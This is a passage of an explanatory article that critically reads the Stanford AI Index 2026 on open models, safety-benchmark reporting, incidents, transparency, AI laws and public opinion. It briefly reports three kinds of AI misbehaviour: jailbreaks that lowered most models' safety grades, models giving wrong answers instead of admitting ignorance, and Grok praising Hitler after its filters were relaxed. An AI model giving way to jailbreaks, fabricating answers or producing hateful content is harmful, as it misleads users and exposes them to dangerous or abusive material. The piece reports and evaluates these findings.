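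OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is another example. It has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, and its developers relied on carefully selecting and deduplicating their training data. Stanford HAI calls its results "comparable" on several benchmarks. That is generous for the only one its staff chart, a set of competition mathematics problems from 2025. OLMo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, so OLMo got three times as many problems wrong. These cases don't show that limited resources made developers more efficient, though they may well have that effect. Companies with plenty of chips also have good reason to use them efficiently, and an American company still had the highest-rated model in March 2026.

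Parli also commented in Wired on the spread of high-quality models, and she expected open-weight models to grow. She has been largely right on both points. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by an investor, Benaich (2026) says DeepSeek-R1 fulfilled an earlier prediction that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common type of release among the notable models of 2025. Uploads to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, have tripled since 2023.

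Developers released 47 of the 102 notable models in 2025 through an API, which lets customers use a model while the developer keeps its parameters private. This was the most common type of release. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest closed models.

Open weights also help users more than they help would-be competitors. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model, and most licenses allow people to adapt it. But in 2025 developers withheld the training code for 81 of the 102 notable models and made it fully open source for only four. Someone who wants to build a rival from scratch still has to work out much of the method and pay for the training.

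Developers also need chips, and they have few suppliers to choose from. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. Customers can now choose among several good models from two countries, but nearly all of the developers depend on TSMC's factories.

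## What does the Index find on safety testing, regulation and public opinion?

AI developers publish much more about what their models can do than about how safe they are. The AI Index staff measure this difference with a table. Each column is a leading model, and each row is a benchmark for responsible AI, such as a test of safety, fairness or factual accuracy. They tick a cell if the developer has published a result for that model on that test, whether or not the model did well.

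### Which developers publish safety results?

For the 2024 edition, the staff compared which of five tests five developers reported results on. The most common was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives honest answers. According to Axios' *Responsible AI's yardstick mess* (2024), OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic used it, while Google and Mistral did not. Meta reported results on three of the five tests, the most of any developer, and Mistral on none. Nestor Maslej, who edited that edition, told Axios that "some of it could be cherry-picking", meaning developers may choose tests on which their models do well, but he said the team didn't know the reason.

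The 2026 table, in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), covers seven models and nine responsible AI tests. Only 5 of its 63 cells show a result, compared with 36 of 63 in a matching table of nine capability benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with results on more than two of the responsible AI tests.

One of the nine, BBQ, measures social bias. A typical question describes two people, perhaps one old and one young, and asks which one did something, without giving enough information to tell. A biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype instead of answering that it doesn't know. Another test, SimpleQA, measures factual accuracy with short questions that have a single correct answer.

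TruthfulQA is not among the nine, so readers can't tell from the two tables whether reporting has improved since 2024, but the tables show that developers still haven't agreed on a shared set of safety tests.

A model may also have been tested even if its cell is empty. Developers run their own evaluations and hire people to attack their models in search of weaknesses, as the staff acknowledge. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel have government institutes that evaluate advanced AI or research its safety. Some developers may also have good reason to skip the tests in the table, several of which date from 2024 or earlier. On HELM Safety, a suite that includes BBQ, most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, so the scores do little to distinguish them.

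But results from private tests are hard to compare. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one company reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests and another reports 95%. If the companies used different requests, a customer can't tell which model is safer. The table therefore shows how little of developers' safety testing outsiders can compare, but it is a poor measure of how much testing developers do.

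### What outside testers found

AILuminate, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation, and grades models from "Poor" to "Excellent". In normal use, most models scored "Good" or "Very Good". The testers then tried jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, and nearly every model's score fell, sometimes by a full grade or more. (The staff say in the chapter's highlights that every score fell.) MLCommons identified the models only by number in this trial version, so customers can't use the results to choose one.

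The staff also report "hallucination rates" of 22% to 94% for 26 models on AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions from the company Artificial Analysis. The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. A rate of 94% therefore doesn't mean that a model got 94% of its answers wrong. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 36 wrong and declines 4, its hallucination rate is 90%.

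In the highlights, the staff merge this result with one from a different test, KaBLE, which measures whether models can tell knowledge from belief. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on questions about true beliefs but 64.4% when the user held a false one. Models did much better when a third person held the false belief. This could matter in medicine, where a doctor needs to know what a patient believes as well as whether it is true.

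Test results also vary with language. On a Slovenian test of everyday reasoning, Mistral Medium 3.1 scored 90.0% in the standard language and 53.2% in the Cerkno dialect. Each question has two possible answers, so 53.2% is barely better than guessing. GPT-5's score fell less, from 99.8% to 88.6%.

In 2023, Parli called for tests that weigh accuracy against bias. The staff now describe several studies of such trade-offs. Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained image classifiers on four sets of faces and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. Adding noise during training protected people's privacy but made the models less fair and cut accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. No method improved all four qualities. Wasif and colleagues found that stronger privacy protection made a shared model for detecting Alzheimer's disease 14.8 points less accurate, and that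 hospitals with less data were affected most. These were specialized systems, so the trade-offs may be much larger or smaller for a chatbot.

### Incidents and transparency

The Index also counts AI incidents, which are publicly documented cases where an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Its main source, the AI Incident Database, recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%.

The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on how people look for them. Human editors check each submission to the AI Incident Database, which makes its records more reliable, but they add cases slowly and cover English-language news best. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to search the news in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

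Both counts have risen sharply, but they depend on news coverage, so part of the increase may come from journalists paying more attention to AI. Neither measures the rate of harm per user. In surveys by the Index staff and McKinsey, the share of businesses reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among the businesses that had incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

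A single total also combines very different problems. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after an update relaxed its safety filters. Earlier that year, the Chinese actor Jin Dong warned that criminals were using deepfake videos of him to swindle his fans. A developer can fix a chatbot's filters, but stopping fraud also requires action from police and online platforms.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about building a model, the model itself and its effects after release. It comes from the same Stanford center as HELM. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

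Stanford HAI concludes that AI companies became less transparent, but the criteria also seem to have changed. A footnote in the chapter lists labor, methods and feedback among the categories, while the chart of 2025 scores omits these and includes usage data and post-deployment monitoring. Some of the fall in the average score may therefore reflect tougher criteria. The average can also change when the researchers add or drop a company.

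Comparisons within a single year are safer. In 2025, IBM scored 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The best-known developers mostly scored well below companies that sell mainly to other businesses, perhaps because business customers ask for more documentation.

### How to count laws

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts the AI-related bills that became law in G20 countries, using Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures. Between 2016 and 2025, the United States passed 25, South Korea 17, France and Japan 10 each, and Italy 9. Stanford HAI changed its method for this edition, so the totals may not match those in earlier editions.

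The AI Index warns that the number of laws doesn't measure their importance. A large bill with many AI provisions counts once, the same as a narrow bill about a single use. China has only one law in the count, but in March 2025 its regulators finalized rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. The national totals leave out the EU's AI Act, even though it applies in France, Germany and Italy.

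The staff count American state laws on AI by searching for bills whose final text includes the phrase "artificial intelligence". They found 150 that became law in 2025. The previous edition's chapter, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025), gave 131 for 2024 and 49 for 2023. The search can miss a law that describes the technology in other words.

The count also doesn't separate laws that restrict AI from laws that protect it. It includes both California's SB 53, which requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols, and Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computers and AI tools.

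The count of federal regulations has the same problem, since a government could raise its total by repealing its own rules. The staff count 58 for 2025, 28 of them from the Executive Office of the President. The 58 include an executive order that replaced the Biden administration's AI safety order and told agencies to undo actions based on it, and a rule on exports of chips and models that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

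The staff have also measured how much attention lawmakers pay to AI. In the 2025 edition, they analyzed mentions of AI in legislative debates. Mentions are an even weaker sign of strict regulation than the number of laws, since politicians who want to ban AI and those who want to subsidize it both add to the total. In the 2026 edition, the staff instead counted witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. There were 5 in 2017, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of the witnesses grew from 13% in the 2017–18 Congress to 37% in the current one, while academia's fell from 26% to 15%. These shares are better evidence of who is in a position to influence lawmakers than the total is.

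### What governments did

The laws themselves show much larger differences between countries than the counts do. These are some of the main measures in the 2026 edition:

| Place | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Has banned certain uses since February 2025, including some predictive policing and emotion recognition; has set duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025 |
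| Italy | Law No. 132/2025 | Adds national rules to the AI Act, including penalties for some unlawful uses |
| South Korea | Framework Act on AI | Supports the AI industry and provides a basis for safeguards |
| Japan | AI promotion act | Promotes research and use, and creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister |
| United States | Take It Down Act | Makes it a crime to share intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them |

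The EU has gone furthest in restricting AI. Japan's law mostly promotes the technology, South Korea's combines promotion with safeguards, and the American law deals with one specific harm.

In most other respects, the US federal government moved toward deregulation in 2025. In December, the White House ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made some federal funding conditional on states avoiding conflicting laws. The order left states free to legislate on child safety, data centers and their own purchases of AI.

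The count of national laws misses this shift, because the White House made it mainly through executive orders, not acts of Congress.

### Public opinion

The Index's best-known figures on public opinion come from surveys by other organizations. Most were at least a year old when Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) came out:

| Finding | Survey | Respondents and date |
|---|---|---|
| 59% say AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% say they make them nervous | Ipsos AI Monitor | 23,216 adults in 30 countries, March–April 2025 |
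| 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly | Ipsos AI Monitor | The American part of the same survey |
| 73% of experts and 23% of the public expect AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs | Pew Research Center | 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 adults in the United States, August–October 2024 |

The first two percentages add up to more than 100 because Ipsos asked about benefits and nervousness separately, and many people must have agreed with both statements. Stanford HAI reports that optimism and anxiety are both rising, and both did rise from 2024 to 2025. Since 2022, though, only the share who see more benefits than drawbacks has risen every year, from 52% to 59%. Nervousness jumped from 39% to 52% between 2022 and 2023, dipped to 50% and then returned to 52%. Because Ipsos has changed the countries it surveys, small changes in either figure may not mean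 much.

Pew's question was about how people will do their jobs over the next 20 years. When Pew asked separately about the number of jobs, 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected fewer, while 5% of the public and 19% of experts expected more. Even among experts, about twice as many expected losses as gains. Pew's experts were authors and presenters at AI conferences, and people who have chosen a career in AI are probably more optimistic about it than most.

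The highlights also contain a serious error about work. The staff write that experts expect AI to assist 80% of American work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. In the body of the chapter, the experts' median forecast is 18%. The forecasts come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and even the highest tenth of them start at a little more than 40%. Quoting only the highlight makes the gap between experts and the public look nearly nine times as large as it is.

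The share of Americans who say they trust their government to regulate AI depends partly on how the question is worded. Ipsos asked about regulating AI "responsibly" and found 31% trust, the lowest of any country it surveyed and below the global average of 54%. When Pew asked in spring 2025 about regulating it "effectively", 44% of Americans expressed trust and 47% distrust. The surveys also used different samples, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

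Despite distrust of the government, more Americans worry about too little federal regulation of AI than too much. In a 2025 survey covering all 50 states, the Civic Health and Institutions Project found that 41% thought regulation would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and the rest were unsure. Missouri tied with Washington for the highest share worried about too little regulation, at 48%, yet Missouri is one of two states with no AI law in the Index's count.

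In a survey by Ipsos and Google, 58% of people worldwide thought that advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI was more important than protecting industries through regulation, which 41% preferred. This seems to suggest less support for regulation, but protecting industries is only one of regulation's purposes. Someone who wants strict safety rules for AI could easily choose medical progress over protecting companies from competition.
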